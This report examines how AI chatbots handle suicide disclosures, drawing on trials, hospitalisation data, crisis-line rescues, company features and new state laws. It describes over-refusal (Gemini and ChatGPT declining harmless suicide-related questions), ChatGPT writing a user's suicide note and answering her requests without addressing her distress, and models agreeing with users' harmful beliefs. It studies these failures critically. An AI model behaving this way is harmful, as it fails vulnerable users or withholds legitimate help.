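People often deflect because they fear that talking about suicide will put the idea into someone's head or make it stronger. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, a review, cites a 2015 survey in which 65% of research ethics committee members worried that suicide research might increase participants' risk. Researchers have tested this fear with randomised trials, which give the best causal evidence in this area.

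*Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs* (2005) tested whether screening questions cause distress or suicidal thoughts in high school students ("iatrogenic" means caused by care itself). The trial randomly assigned students in a two-day screening programme to be asked about suicide or not. According to Education Week's *Suicide Prevention* (2005), more than 2,300 students in New York state took part, and those who answered the suicide questions were no more likely to be depressed or to report suicidal thoughts than those who did not.

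The result also held for students who were already depressed. PsychiatryOnline reported that 18.9% of the depressed students who had seen the questions expressed suicidal ideation, compared with 23.8% of those who had not. Gould, one of the researchers, suggested that being asked may have been a relief. A five-point gap in one subgroup is weak evidence of a benefit, but it gives no sign of harm.

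Later studies had similar results. *Impact of screening for risk of suicide*, a trial in London general practices, found that screening people with signs of depression did not appear to make them feel that life was not worth living. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) pooled 13 articles and found no significant harm. *What's the harm in asking?* reviewed 17 studies, including eight randomised trials, and found that asking had no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress. The two reviews probably share many studies, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

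Asking repeatedly seems no worse. *Asking preadolescents about suicide* followed 194 children aged 8 to 12 through a year of repeated screening and found no associated increase in suicidal thoughts. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* surveyed patients by phone for four weeks and also found no harm overall, although a few patients gave negative feedback.

*Is suicide assessment harmful to participants?* (Harris and Goh) randomly assigned 259 people to answer either intensive questions about suicide and death or a questionnaire on quality of life. The suicide questions did no harm on average, but 24% of people reacted negatively to them and 20% positively. A chatbot that asks about suicide is therefore likely to upset some users. Studies of this size also can't rule out a small increase in suicide attempts, because attempts are too rare.

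These trials remove one justification for deflection without showing that deflection does harm. They compared asking about suicide with not asking, and no participant disclosed suicidal thoughts to a listener who then changed the subject. The results support having a chatbot ask plainly whether a user is thinking about suicide, as the protocol tested by Goel and colleagues instructs models to do. But the trials used brief, fixed questions, so they provide much less evidence about the effects of a chatbot discussing suicide with someone every night for months.

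### Staying in contact afterwards

The alternative to deflection could also include contact after the first conversation, as in the safety plans with follow-up calls that Ross and colleagues evaluated. A safety plan typically lists a person's triggers, ways of coping and people to contact. People made the calls in that programme, so its estimated benefit can't be transferred to a chatbot that draws up a plan and leaves the user to follow it.

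*Development and preliminary evaluation of a suicidal risk assessment protocol* describes a system much closer to an online flag. The 780 participants in a trial for people with bowel disease filled in a depression questionnaire, and the database alerted the researchers when an answer suggested a risk of suicide. It flagged 41 people, and a trained researcher phoned them, asked about their suicidal thoughts and told them about professional services.

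Forty of the 41 agreed to the assessment. The researchers judged 24 to be at low risk, 16 at medium risk and nobody at high risk, although 12 had attempted suicide before. All but two wanted information about services. People in a medical trial already know and presumably trust the team, so a stranger's call might be less welcome. Without a control group, nobody can tell whether the calls prevented anything. But most of the low-risk participants did not resent a call that a stricter system would have counted as a false alarm.

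Well-intentioned contact doesn't guarantee a benefit. *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men*, a review, found no significant effect on suicidal ideation in any of five randomised trials. One of the programmes, Contact+Connect, had no significant effect on suicide attempts either. Engagement can't be assumed to save lives just because deflection feels cold, since trials of human programmes have often failed to find that benefit.

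### The case for handing over

A chatbot can't visit anyone, remove a danger from the house or arrange treatment. Ajmani and colleagues cite research that crisis lines reduce callers' immediate risk, although few people call after seeing a number without context. One woman whom Tang and colleagues interviewed avoided the 988 line because it had once checked her location and she feared a police visit.

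Most of the professionals in that study wanted chatbots to refer people in crisis to human care. One argued from the principle of doing no harm that deferring to a professional is the safest default, because nobody can predict what a chatbot will write or how a suicidal person will take it. Another doubted that an AI could judge a person's mood without seeing them. They accepted that referral has drawbacks. One said a bare crisis number could feel as though "the AI is hanging up on them", and another expected a hopeless person to conclude that even the AI did not want to help.

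California's law on companion chatbots requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Tang and colleagues worry that such rules encourage standard replies that protect the company legally but don't meet the user's needs.

A chatbot can give a referral as part of a conversation or in place of one. Suppose the grieving user writes, a week after his letter to the bank, that he wants to be with his mother. The chatbot could say that it is sorry but can't discuss this, and give him a crisis number in place of a conversation. Or it could acknowledge how much he misses her, ask whether he is thinking of killing himself, give the same number and ask what would make calling easier. One professional suggested asking which of two crisis services the person would rather use, because choosing is a small step towards calling. The evidence from human listeners favours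 the second reply. The clinicians' argument for handing over is compatible with it, because they object to a chatbot that goes on treating someone by itself.

#### Sophie Rottenberg and "Harry"

Sophie Rottenberg's death shows why they worry. From autumn 2024 she used ChatGPT for recipes and job applications, but she had also told it to act as a therapist called Harry. She died in February 2025. Months later her best friend found the conversations on her laptop, and her mother, Laura Reiley, shared the nearly 1,800-page log with NPR.

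When Rottenberg told ChatGPT that she was having suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her a six-step list that included seeing a therapist, making a safety plan and calling 988. It is unclear whether she called. ChatGPT went on answering her questions about sleep, medication and daily routines, and eventually wrote the note she left for her parents.

Reiley thinks her daughter found the advice easy to ignore, partly because it came in so many bullet points. She also believes that without Harry, her daughter would have told her friends, parents or therapist more about her pain and "might be alive today". Nobody can know this, and Rottenberg, who was deeply ashamed of her condition, might have told no one. But if Reiley is right, sympathetic engagement can also do harm by taking the place of people who could have acted.

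The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, thought ChatGPT had responded to Rottenberg's requests and not to her state of mind. A therapist would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first, and asked what they had been like that day and what had set them off. Whiteside also thought Rottenberg's silence towards her therapist "really warranted an exploration of why". ChatGPT told Rottenberg to seek professional support but never found out why she hadn't told the therapist she already had.

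The case is therefore a poor argument for deflection, even though a chatbot kept talking to someone who then died. Rottenberg had the helpline number, so a reply containing only that number would have given her nothing new. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a person with suicidal intent needs to reach a human trained to assess the danger and get them into care. She would like companies to work with services such as 988 so that a trained person could join the conversation.

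## What happens when a false alarm brings in police, hospitals, schools or family?

Wilcox's proposal would add a trained person to a conversation the user is already having. Most escalation is blunter. A relative phones a hotline, a counsellor sends an ambulance or a school rings a parent, and the person they are worried about may only find out when somebody knocks on the door. This may save a life if the alarm is right, but a false alarm also has consequences for the person, ranging from an awkward text message to several days on a locked ward.

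False alarms are hard to count once someone has intervened, because the intervention can change the outcome. If police visit someone who is still alive a month later, the visit may have prevented a suicide or it may have been unnecessary. Finding out requires comparing people who were visited with similar people who were not. The most careful comparison of this kind concerns involuntary hospitalisation.

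### Involuntary hospitalisation

*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studies Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. A relative or neighbour there who thinks mental illness has made someone dangerous can phone a county official to request an evaluation. The official approves 84% of these requests. Police then take the person to an emergency department, where a doctor decides whether the person is a danger to themselves or others. The doctor, who need not be a psychiatrist, can order a stay of up to five days, and a court can extend it. Police officers and doctors can also start the process without the phone call.

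The study covers 16,630 people aged 18 to 64 whom doctors first evaluated between 2014 and 2023. Doctors hospitalised 78% of them. Black people made up 28% of the sample but 13.5% of the county's population. Public Source's *Amanda, I’m so sorry. The cops are here* reports that in 2021, people petitioned to have Black adults in the county committed 2.4 times as often as white adults.

#### How doctors' disagreements reveal an effect

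Emanuel and colleagues relied on chance in which doctor evaluated each patient, because comparing hospitalised patients with released ones would be misleading. Doctors presumably keep the people who seem most ill. The evaluation must take place within two hours of the patient's arrival, so the next free doctor takes the case. Among patients who arrive at the same hospital during the same kind of shift, the choice of doctor is close to random.

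That choice matters a great deal. Doctors near the lenient end of the range hospitalised 64% of their patients, and those near the strict end hospitalised 93%. Suppose a lenient doctor and a strict doctor each see 1,000 similar patients. The strict doctor hospitalises 290 more of them. If three more of the strict doctor's patients then die, and the two doctors differ in no other way that matters, the extra hospital stays must account for those deaths:

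effect of a hospital stay = extra deaths ÷ extra hospital stays = 3 ÷ 290 ≈ 1 percentage point

The three deaths are hypothetical, but the example produces about the same result as the study. Patients whom both doctors would hospitalise, or both would release, don't affect the result, because they get the same treatment from either doctor. The estimate therefore applies only to "judgment call" patients, whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would release. They made up about 43% of the sample.

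| Judgment-call patients, within three months | If released | If hospitalised |
|---|---:|---:|
| Charged with a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Died by suicide or drug overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |

Hospitalisation nearly doubled the table's measures of violence and suicide, the two dangers it was supposed to prevent. The first row counts criminal charges, an imperfect measure of violence. The second row includes accidental overdoses, so it doesn't show that suicides alone nearly doubled.

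The "if released" column also gives a rough idea of how many of these patients were false alarms. At most 4.4% of judgment-call patients would have died in one of these ways or faced a violent charge within three months of being sent home, assuming nobody appears in both rows. Some of the remaining 95% or more might still have survived a suicide attempt or hurt somebody without being charged.

#### Why hospital might make things worse

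Patients who were hospitalised on a judgment call earned about $1,100 less in the three months after the evaluation than they otherwise would have, a loss equal to 19% of what employed patients had typically been earning. Many employers treat several days' unexplained absence as a resignation. Among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the previous year, hospitalisation raised shelter use by 1.5 percentage points in the first month. Emanuel and colleagues found no sign that hospitalisation led patients to take their medication more reliably or make much more use of outpatient care.

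Lost work probably doesn't fully explain the additional deaths. Among people held for five days or fewer, deaths rose even though the researchers found no significant fall in earnings. They considered whether patients had lost their tolerance for drugs in hospital and then overdosed after leaving, but the timing of the deaths did not fit well, and deaths also rose among people with no diagnosed drug problem.

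#### Objections to the study

The method depends on two assumptions, and deBoer doubts both in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*. One is that patients reach doctors at random. The researchers checked this and found that characteristics such as age, sex and past arrests predicted who was hospitalised, but not which kind of doctor a patient saw. Patients could still differ in some hidden way, but a busy emergency department would have to assign them to doctors based on that difference, and the county's records would have to miss it.

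The other assumption is that doctors affect later outcomes only by deciding whom to hospitalise. Nobody can test this fully. It is more plausible because different doctors treat patients on the ward, but doctors who hospitalise fewer people might also be better at calming patients down or arranging care for those who go home. That would make hospitalisation look more harmful than it is.

The sample is also too small to show who is harmed most. Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025) is the researchers' own summary of the study. A reader pointed out in the comments that the effect on violent charges did not appear among patients the police brought in. The researchers replied that they had too few of these cases to be confident that the effect was absent.

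#### Clear emergencies

The results do not apply to patients whom every doctor would hospitalise. A simple comparison of everyone in the sample found no significant difference in deaths or violent charges between hospitalised and released patients. This could be because hospital helped the clear emergencies and harmed the borderline cases, though other explanations are possible. Among American veterans who sought urgent care, admission was associated with fewer later suicide attempts in those who had attempted suicide within the past day, but generally not in those who had only had suicidal thoughts.

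Emanuel and colleagues conclude in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a companion to the study, that the county overuses involuntary hospitalisation, but they warn against concluding that all involuntary hospitalisations do more harm than good. The county's doctors hospitalise an unusually high share of patients, perhaps partly because a man with a history of involuntary hospitalisation shot nine people at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 2012. Where doctors hospitalise fewer people, the borderline cases would be more seriously ill and might benefit.

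A person whom software flags by mistake is unlikely to look like a clear emergency to a doctor. If the flag leads to an emergency department, the doctor will probably either release them or consider their case a judgment call, and the evidence of harm is strongest for judgment-call patients.

### Whether people disclose again

Involuntary hospitalization can also make people less open about their distress. Jones, Gius and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the impact of involuntary psychiatric hospitalization*, interviewed 40 people aged 16 to 27 who had been hospitalized this way. Three-quarters said it had damaged their trust. Some had become unwilling to tell anyone about suicidal feelings, and some kept seeing a clinician after discharge but hid those feelings.

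This may explain why other research found no effect on treatment. *Perceived Coercion at Hospital Admission and Adherence to Mental Health Treatment* followed 825 patients after discharge. Those who felt they had been coerced into hospital were no less likely to take their medication or attend appointments. But patients can attend appointments without mentioning that they want to die. Emanuel and colleagues also cite Jordan and McNiel, who found that patients who felt coerced were more likely to attempt suicide later.

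People react differently to being hospitalized. Aftab, LaGrotta and colleagues surveyed 62 patients in the Cleveland area, most of whom had agreed to go into hospital, for *Impact of Psychiatric Hospitalization on Trust, Disclosure and Working Alliance* (2019). After their stay, 36% were less likely to tell their psychiatrist about thoughts of harming themselves, and another 36% were more likely to. Patients whom the police had taken to hospital were more inclined to disclose such thoughts than the others, contrary to what critics of police involvement would predict. But that group had only 17 patients, and the people who chose to answer the survey mostly got on well with their psychiatrists. Some people are later glad of the intervention. One person interviewed for *Backed into a Corner*, a study in British Columbia, doubted that they would have survived without being taken to hospital.

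Fear of being hospitalised can keep people from disclosing suicidal thoughts, even if they have never been in hospital. In *Non-disclosing youth*, 39% of surveyed young people who had both suicidal thoughts and access to a mental health professional had not told that professional about the thoughts. Their reasons varied, but other studies suggest that fear of hospital is one of them. In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, a student at a university outside their home state was "very hesitant" to be honest with a counsellor because they did not know what the counsellor would have to report.

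Others disclose only part of the truth. *I just held it to myself*, a study of people who had suicidal thoughts during or after pregnancy, quotes a participant who told her therapist about the thoughts but not how close she was to acting on them. Another participant played down thoughts of harming herself because she expected her clinicians to commit her before trying therapy or medication. She had no plan and did not think she was in danger, but her fear of being a false positive led her to give her clinicians less accurate information.

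Needless escalation can harm more people than the person who experiences it. People who hear about a case may hide the signs of distress that clinicians and software depend on. No study has measured how large this effect is.

### Crisis lines and unwanted rescues

Crisis lines can send emergency services without the caller's consent. On the American 988 line, counsellors are supposed to do so only when they believe a caller is at imminent risk and gentler methods have failed. They can't see a caller's exact location, but CBS News reports that in rare situations they can ask an emergency dispatcher to try to locate the call.

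Vibrant Emotional Health's *Imminent Risk Data White Paper* (2024), from the organisation that runs 988, puts the use of emergency services at under 2% of calls historically. Becker's Behavioral Health's *2% of 988 calls require ‘invasive intervention’* gives more detail for the year to September 2021, before the line adopted its present number:

| | Calls | Share of all calls |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answered by 38 centres | 336,894 | 100% |
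| Caller at imminent risk of suicide | 10,665 | 3.2% |
| Rescue with the caller's agreement | 2,705 | 0.8% |
| Rescue without the caller's agreement | 2,258 | 0.7% |

For most callers, an unwanted rescue is very unlikely. But the figure of 0.7% includes all the callers who were never in immediate danger. If every unwanted rescue involved someone whom a counsellor had judged to be at imminent risk, the chance for that group was much higher:

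2,258 ÷ 10,665 = 21%

A caller on the verge of suicide therefore has reason to worry that someone will be sent to their door, even though this is rare overall.

In later data, about 1% of calls to 988 led to a rescue that the caller had not agreed to. *Data Suggest Only 1% Of People Who Call 988* reports that the data cover around 2 million calls between 2019 and 2023, which would mean about 20,000 such rescues. The calls came from only a fraction of the line's more than 200 centres. CBS News adds that the data don't show how many of these rescues involved the police rather than paramedics.

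They also don't show how many were false alarms, because nobody knows what the callers would have done if left alone. Vibrant Emotional Health acknowledges that rates of calling emergency services differ between studies. Differences between callers may explain some of that variation, but counsellors may also judge the same danger differently, as the doctors in Pittsburgh did.

Many people have heard that a call to 988 can bring the police. Crime and Justice News' *Calling 988 In Mental Health Crisis Rarely Prompts 'Emergency Rescue'* cites a Pew Charitable Trusts survey in which around 1 in 5 adults had such worries. The survey didn't measure how many people in danger decide against calling, but Tang and colleagues interviewed one woman who had stopped using 988 for this reason. Minority groups may have more reason to avoid calling because they face a higher risk of police violence.

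Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for an end to all interventions without consent. It argues that 988 has made them routine while withholding information about them from the public. Vibrant Emotional Health regards them as a last resort and thinks greater openness would build trust. Ending them would remove callers' fear of them, but counsellors could no longer intervene when a caller was about to die and refused help. Vibrant's position is easier to defend for those few callers, provided it publishes enough for outsiders to see whether counsellors use them only as a last resort.

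ChatGPT often refers users to crisis lines, so its referrals can also lead to emergency intervention. On a help page, OpenAI tries to reassure users that these lines rarely involve emergency services and will first try to work with the caller. This is accurate for callers in general, but for a user who has just described a plan, a rescue is possible, though still less likely than not.

### Schools

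Many American schools use software such as Gaggle to scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm, violence, bullying and other problems. A flag can reach a counsellor, a parent or the police. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that Gaggle had flagged about 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework. These figures cover every kind of alert, so the share of suicide alerts that were false could be higher or lower.

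Mistakes at school can harm students because the people who receive the alerts also have power over them. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over a joke about violence that the software had flagged. Reporters looking at alerts in Vancouver, Washington, found some that may have revealed to staff that a student was gay or transgender. An alert like that can do harm even if the student really is distressed.

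Some alerts do bring help in time. The New York Times described a case in Neosho, Missouri, where a rival product picked up a 16-year-old's message to a friend about killing herself. A school counsellor received the alert at night and sent it to the police, who woke the girl's mother. The girl had already begun a suicide attempt, and they got her to hospital. Without the alert, it seems unlikely that anyone would have acted that night. But a few such cases can't show whether monitoring reduces suicides overall, or how many students now keep their worse thoughts off school laptops.

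### Samaritans Radar and Facebook

Automated distress alerts appeared on social networks before they appeared in chatbots. In October 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, an app that searched tweets for phrases suggesting distress and emailed its users when someone they followed posted one. The people whose tweets it scanned had not agreed to this and did not know when it had flagged them. Critics pointed out that a bully or an abusive former partner could use the app to learn when a target was in distress. Samaritans suspended it after little more than a week.

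Facebook began using software in 2017 to find posts and videos that suggested a risk of suicide. Its reviewers could contact emergency services or send the user information about support. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people. That number doesn't show how many of them had been in danger or how the visits went.

Both systems monitored people without asking for their consent. Radar let a follower decide whether to watch someone, while Facebook made that decision itself. Designers of later systems have tried to give users more say, at least if they are adults.

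### Parents and trusted contacts

When ChatGPT notifies a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's, help could come within minutes from someone in the next room. But parents had the lowest average rating for helpfulness in the survey by Rodriguez and colleagues. If a teenager's distress is about a parent, even a correct notice may go to the wrong person. OpenAI's announcements don't include the number of false alarms.

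In May 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, an optional feature that can alert a friend or relative chosen by an adult user. The chosen person must accept within a week, and either person can end the arrangement at any time. Before a notice goes out, ChatGPT encourages the user to contact that person and suggests how to start the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that a notice "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

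A false alarm does less harm under this design than under any other in this area. The user has chosen who will hear about it and gets a warning first, and a mistake will probably lead to a phone call from a worried friend. So it is reasonable to act on weaker evidence than would justify sending the police. The main weakness is that the design doesn't help people who haven't signed up.

In September 2026, NPR found that the feature was hard to discover. Neither the reporter nor her editor had ever seen ChatGPT mention it, and it didn't come up when a colleague opened a new account. When the colleague asked about it, ChatGPT at first suggested she might be thinking of another app. She seems to have been using the voice version, where the feature doesn't yet work, so ChatGPT may respond better in typed conversations. OpenAI said that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who types about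 suicidal thoughts. The company described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

Wilcox told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. Whiteside found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone who was very upset. In focus groups she ran with colleagues, participants, many of whom had survived a suicide attempt, had asked for something similar that they could set up while thinking clearly. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman was less hopeful about people who have never told anyone. Those who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and a prompt from a chatbot may not persuade them to name a friend.

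In August 2025, OpenAI's policy was not to refer self-harm cases to the police, but it soon made an exception for teenagers. In September, Altman wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it could not, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm. For adults, the announcement of Trusted Contact describes a notice to the chosen person and no referral to the police. This is consistent with the August policy, but the announcement doesn't restate it. Adults deciding how much to tell ChatGPT would benefit from a clear statement of whether OpenAI might contact the police.

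## What else can a system do with a distress signal?

A system can use a distress cue to change how it replies. A chatbot can add a sentence of concern and still answer the question. This needs very little evidence that someone is in danger, whereas calling the police or cutting off the conversation needs good evidence.

### Three messages and four approaches

The grieving user wants help with a letter to his mother's bank. A second user writes, "Some nights I hope I don't wake up," and asks for nothing. A third writes, "I can't do this any more," and asks for details that could help her hurt herself.

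Developers and clinicians have proposed four main ways to handle messages like these. One system can use several of them at once.

| Approach | Grief and a bank letter | A wish not to wake up | Distress and a dangerous request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion | Write the letter | Reply in full, since there is nothing to withhold | Withhold the details and respond to the rest |
| Direct question | Write the letter, and perhaps ask how he is coping | Ask whether the user is thinking of suicide | Ask whether she is safe right now |
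| Graded reply | Give ordinary help | Talk, ask about suicide and mention a crisis line | Keep it short and focus on immediate safety |
| Banner | Write the letter, possibly with a helpline notice beside it | Show the notice beside a normal reply | Show the notice, but still withhold the details |

A refusal makes least sense for the second user, who hasn't asked for anything.

### Withholding only the dangerous part

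OpenAI introduced safe completion with GPT-5 in August 2025. It had trained its older models to either comply or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how fragile this approach was. o3, one of these older models, fully answered a technical question about fireworks but refused to give the same facts when the request was worded slightly more suspiciously.

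Safe completion judges the reply instead of the user. The model first learns to choose between a full answer, general guidance without usable detail, and a polite refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It then practises on many prompts, and each reply earns a reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A reply can count as helpful by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's wellbeing in some other way. To use invented scores for the third user, a full answer might get 1 × 0 = 0 and a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A reply that withheld the details but responded to her distress and helped her find support might get 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The formula multiplies the two scores so that no amount of helpfulness can make up for a dangerous answer.

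Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of those from the model trained to refuse. The reviewers found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other model's in 30%. In a separate test on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 points on malicious ones, though those two models differed in many ways besides their safety training.

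Yuan and colleagues list topics including crime, sexual content, hate speech and private data, but not suicide or self-harm. Under their policy on wrongdoing, the model should also disengage when a user states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information requested is harmless. That may be sensible when someone wants to blow up a building, but if it were applied to people who want to die, the model would turn away those who had been most open. OpenAI trains its models to respond supportively to users who want to hurt themselves, but this experiment didn't test that training.

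Other researchers have tried to improve how models refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the model's decision to refuse but steers the wording towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Asking, grading and showing a banner

Chatbots seem to notice signs of suicide risk much more reliably than they ask about them. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation, giving 270 ratings per question. Only four ratings faulted a chatbot for missing signs of risk, but 144 (53%) faulted it for not finding out whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe.

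A direct question also works as a second test. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 people, 40 of whom are suicidal, and a chatbot asks all of them. If half of the suicidal people and 2% of the others say yes, the chatbot gets a "yes" from 20 suicidal people and about 19 others. About 51% of the people who say yes are then suicidal, compared with 4% of everyone flagged. But the other 20 suicidal people say no, so a "no" is a poor reason to stop paying attention.

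Saltz and Leibowicz describe QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer), a method that crisis workers already teach to members of the public. People with brief training ask someone about suicide, persuade them to seek care and direct them to it. One person Saltz and Leibowicz consulted suggested that chatbots might fill this role instead of acting as emergency services.

Graded replies add instructions for what to do after the answer. The clinician protocol that Goel and colleagues tested made replies much less risky in nearly every comparison. The grading is the weak point, since even the best model in Krishnan and colleagues' study often chose the wrong severity level. Developers can limit the harm from these errors by making neighbouring levels similar, so that someone graded one level too high gets an extra question and a phone number rather than a completely different kind of conversation.

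A banner is the simplest of the four approaches. When Anthropic's banner appears, Claude is meant to stay supportive, because crisis workers try to reduce isolation and make sure people feel heard. The company's protocol describes this approach as consistent with the evidence on crisis intervention, but cites no trial of the banner itself. A mistaken banner does the grieving user very little harm, at least the first time. The banner is warranted for the third user, but it doesn't help her much if the reply beside it contains the details she asked for.

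### Carrying warning signs into later chats

OpenAI's safety summaries address risk that is spread across separate conversations, which none of these approaches can catch alone. The third user could mention her despair on Monday and ask for the dangerous details on Thursday, in a new chat where the question looks like idle curiosity. A summary of the first conversation could help ChatGPT recognise the danger in the second. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much to include and how long to keep using it.

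In tests spanning several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, improved its rate of safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates or say whether these were relative gains or percentage points. If the starting rate were 50%, a relative gain of 39% would raise it to about 70%, while a gain of 39 points would raise it to 89%. The tests also used deliberately difficult cases, so neither figure describes everyday use.

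OpenAI's check on ordinary chats reveals little about the people who have notes. A better test of false alarms would be to send the same harmless request for each of those people with and without the note. The number of replies that became more guarded with the note would show how much the notes hurt them.

Suppose the grieving user writes at two in the morning that he wants to be with his mother, and ten days later asks how to give away her piano. Giving away possessions can be a warning sign, so a gentle question might be welcome. But he may only be clearing her house, and a crisis message could teach him that one bad night will affect how the system responds to him in later conversations. He might then say less on the next bad night.

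A note can be accurate and relevant to suicide but still out of date. The average relevance score was 4.93 out of 5, but suicidal states in Coppersmith and colleagues' study typically lasted only one to three hours. A past suicide attempt matters for much longer. Saltz and Leibowicz count past attempts and self-harm among the most reliable signs of future risk. It would make sense for a note about a passing wish to die to expire sooner than a note about an attempt. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many days a note lasts or whether users can read or correct it.

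### Hand over at once, or keep talking?

Companies differ on how a system should respond to a clear disclosure. Saltz and Leibowicz compared their public policies in February 2026. They report that when a message seems very likely to concern suicide or self-harm, Google's policy is for Gemini to redirect the user to crisis resources and not continue the conversation. OpenAI's approach combined referral with empathy and "grounding" exercises, which help a distressed person focus on their surroundings.

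The case for quickly handing users over to a human rests partly on how chatbots fail. OpenAI's safeguards can weaken in long exchanges, so every additional message adds risk. Models also tend to agree with users, which is dangerous when a user believes that everyone would be better off without them. A clinician who continues the conversation has training, a duty of care and legal obligations that a chatbot lacks. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a 2025 review by Common Sense Media, a child safety nonprofit, which warned that a chatbot's empathetic tone could delay teenagers in getting human help.

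Critics of immediate handover respond that giving someone a phone number isn't the same as caring for them. Saltz and Leibowicz quote McBain and colleagues, who call automatic referrals "hard stops" and say they may be a missed opportunity. Saltz and Leibowicz add that cutting off someone in crisis may itself be harmful, and that telling a person to call 988 isn't a safety plan.

Rules triggered by the topic also affect people who aren't in crisis. In tests by McBain and colleagues, Gemini would not directly answer a question about how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. ChatGPT declined to recommend online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, which is close to refusing a referral. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

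A "warm handoff", in which one clinical provider personally connects a patient with the next, might satisfy both sides. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which warm handoffs worked better than electronic referrals. They wrote their primer for a March 2026 workshop attended by more than 50 people, including staff from AI companies and people who had been suicidal. Participants identified the warm handoff as a central design problem that remains largely unsolved for chatbots.

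The danger of long conversations is a good reason to limit how long a chatbot counsels someone, but a weak reason to stop at the first disclosure. Asking about immediate danger and helping the user prepare for a call might take five messages, whereas Sophie Rottenberg's conversations with "Harry" lasted for months. No trial has compared an immediate handover with a short conversation that leads to one, so the best number of messages is unknown.

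### What the new laws reward

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. It also requires crisis referrals and evidence-based measurement of suicidal ideation. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes that the law defines neither "evidence-based" nor "suicidal ideation". Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) adds that the law's definition of a companion chatbot may also cover general assistants.

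New York had acted slightly earlier. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) obliges operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service. The law took effect on 5 November 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes that the law doesn't explain what counts as an "expression" of self-harm.

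Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that twelve states had passed such laws by September 2026, and that all twelve require both detection and referral. Nine take effect in 2027. Oregon's law also requires "additional intervention" for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, but Gluck notes that it doesn't define the term.

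The newest laws focus on children. California's governor signed SB 1119, Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and could be liable if they fail to act. A California Senate summary describes a narrower duty, which applies when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm or the operator knows that the child has self-harmed. New York followed in October with a law that, among other things, bars chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). That ban concerns what the chatbot writes, so it gives companies less reason to flag users.

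Duties to detect and refer do reward over-flagging, at least on paper. A company that misses a disclosure may face a lawsuit, while a needless helpline notice costs it almost nothing. Suppose 1 in 100 missed disclosures led to a $1,000 award, so that the average miss cost $10, and each needless notice cost one cent in lost goodwill. The company would save money by showing the notice whenever the chance of a real disclosure was above:

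0.01 ÷ (10 + 0.01) ≈ 0.1%

A low threshold for showing a banner may suit users too. The same incentive is more worrying when the required response is a call to a parent, because a false alarm can do real harm at home and the company doesn't suffer that harm. The words "credible" and "imminent" in the Senate's summary are therefore important.

California's reporting rules won't reveal over-flagging. From July 2027, operators must report how many referrals they issued in the previous year, but not how many were mistaken, how many disclosures they missed or how many conversations took place. A high number could mean that a detector is sensitive, that it often flags people by mistake or that the app has many unhappy users. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill also required regular independent audits. Auditors could have looked into false alarms, but legislators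 removed the requirement.

Another reporting rule could encourage deflection. Operators must describe their protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". Read literally, this favours a chatbot that won't discuss suicide at all, which conflicts with the advice to ask about it directly. But the law doesn't require operators to end the conversation, and a full reply with a crisis notice appears to satisfy the duty to refer.

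### Testing for both kinds of error

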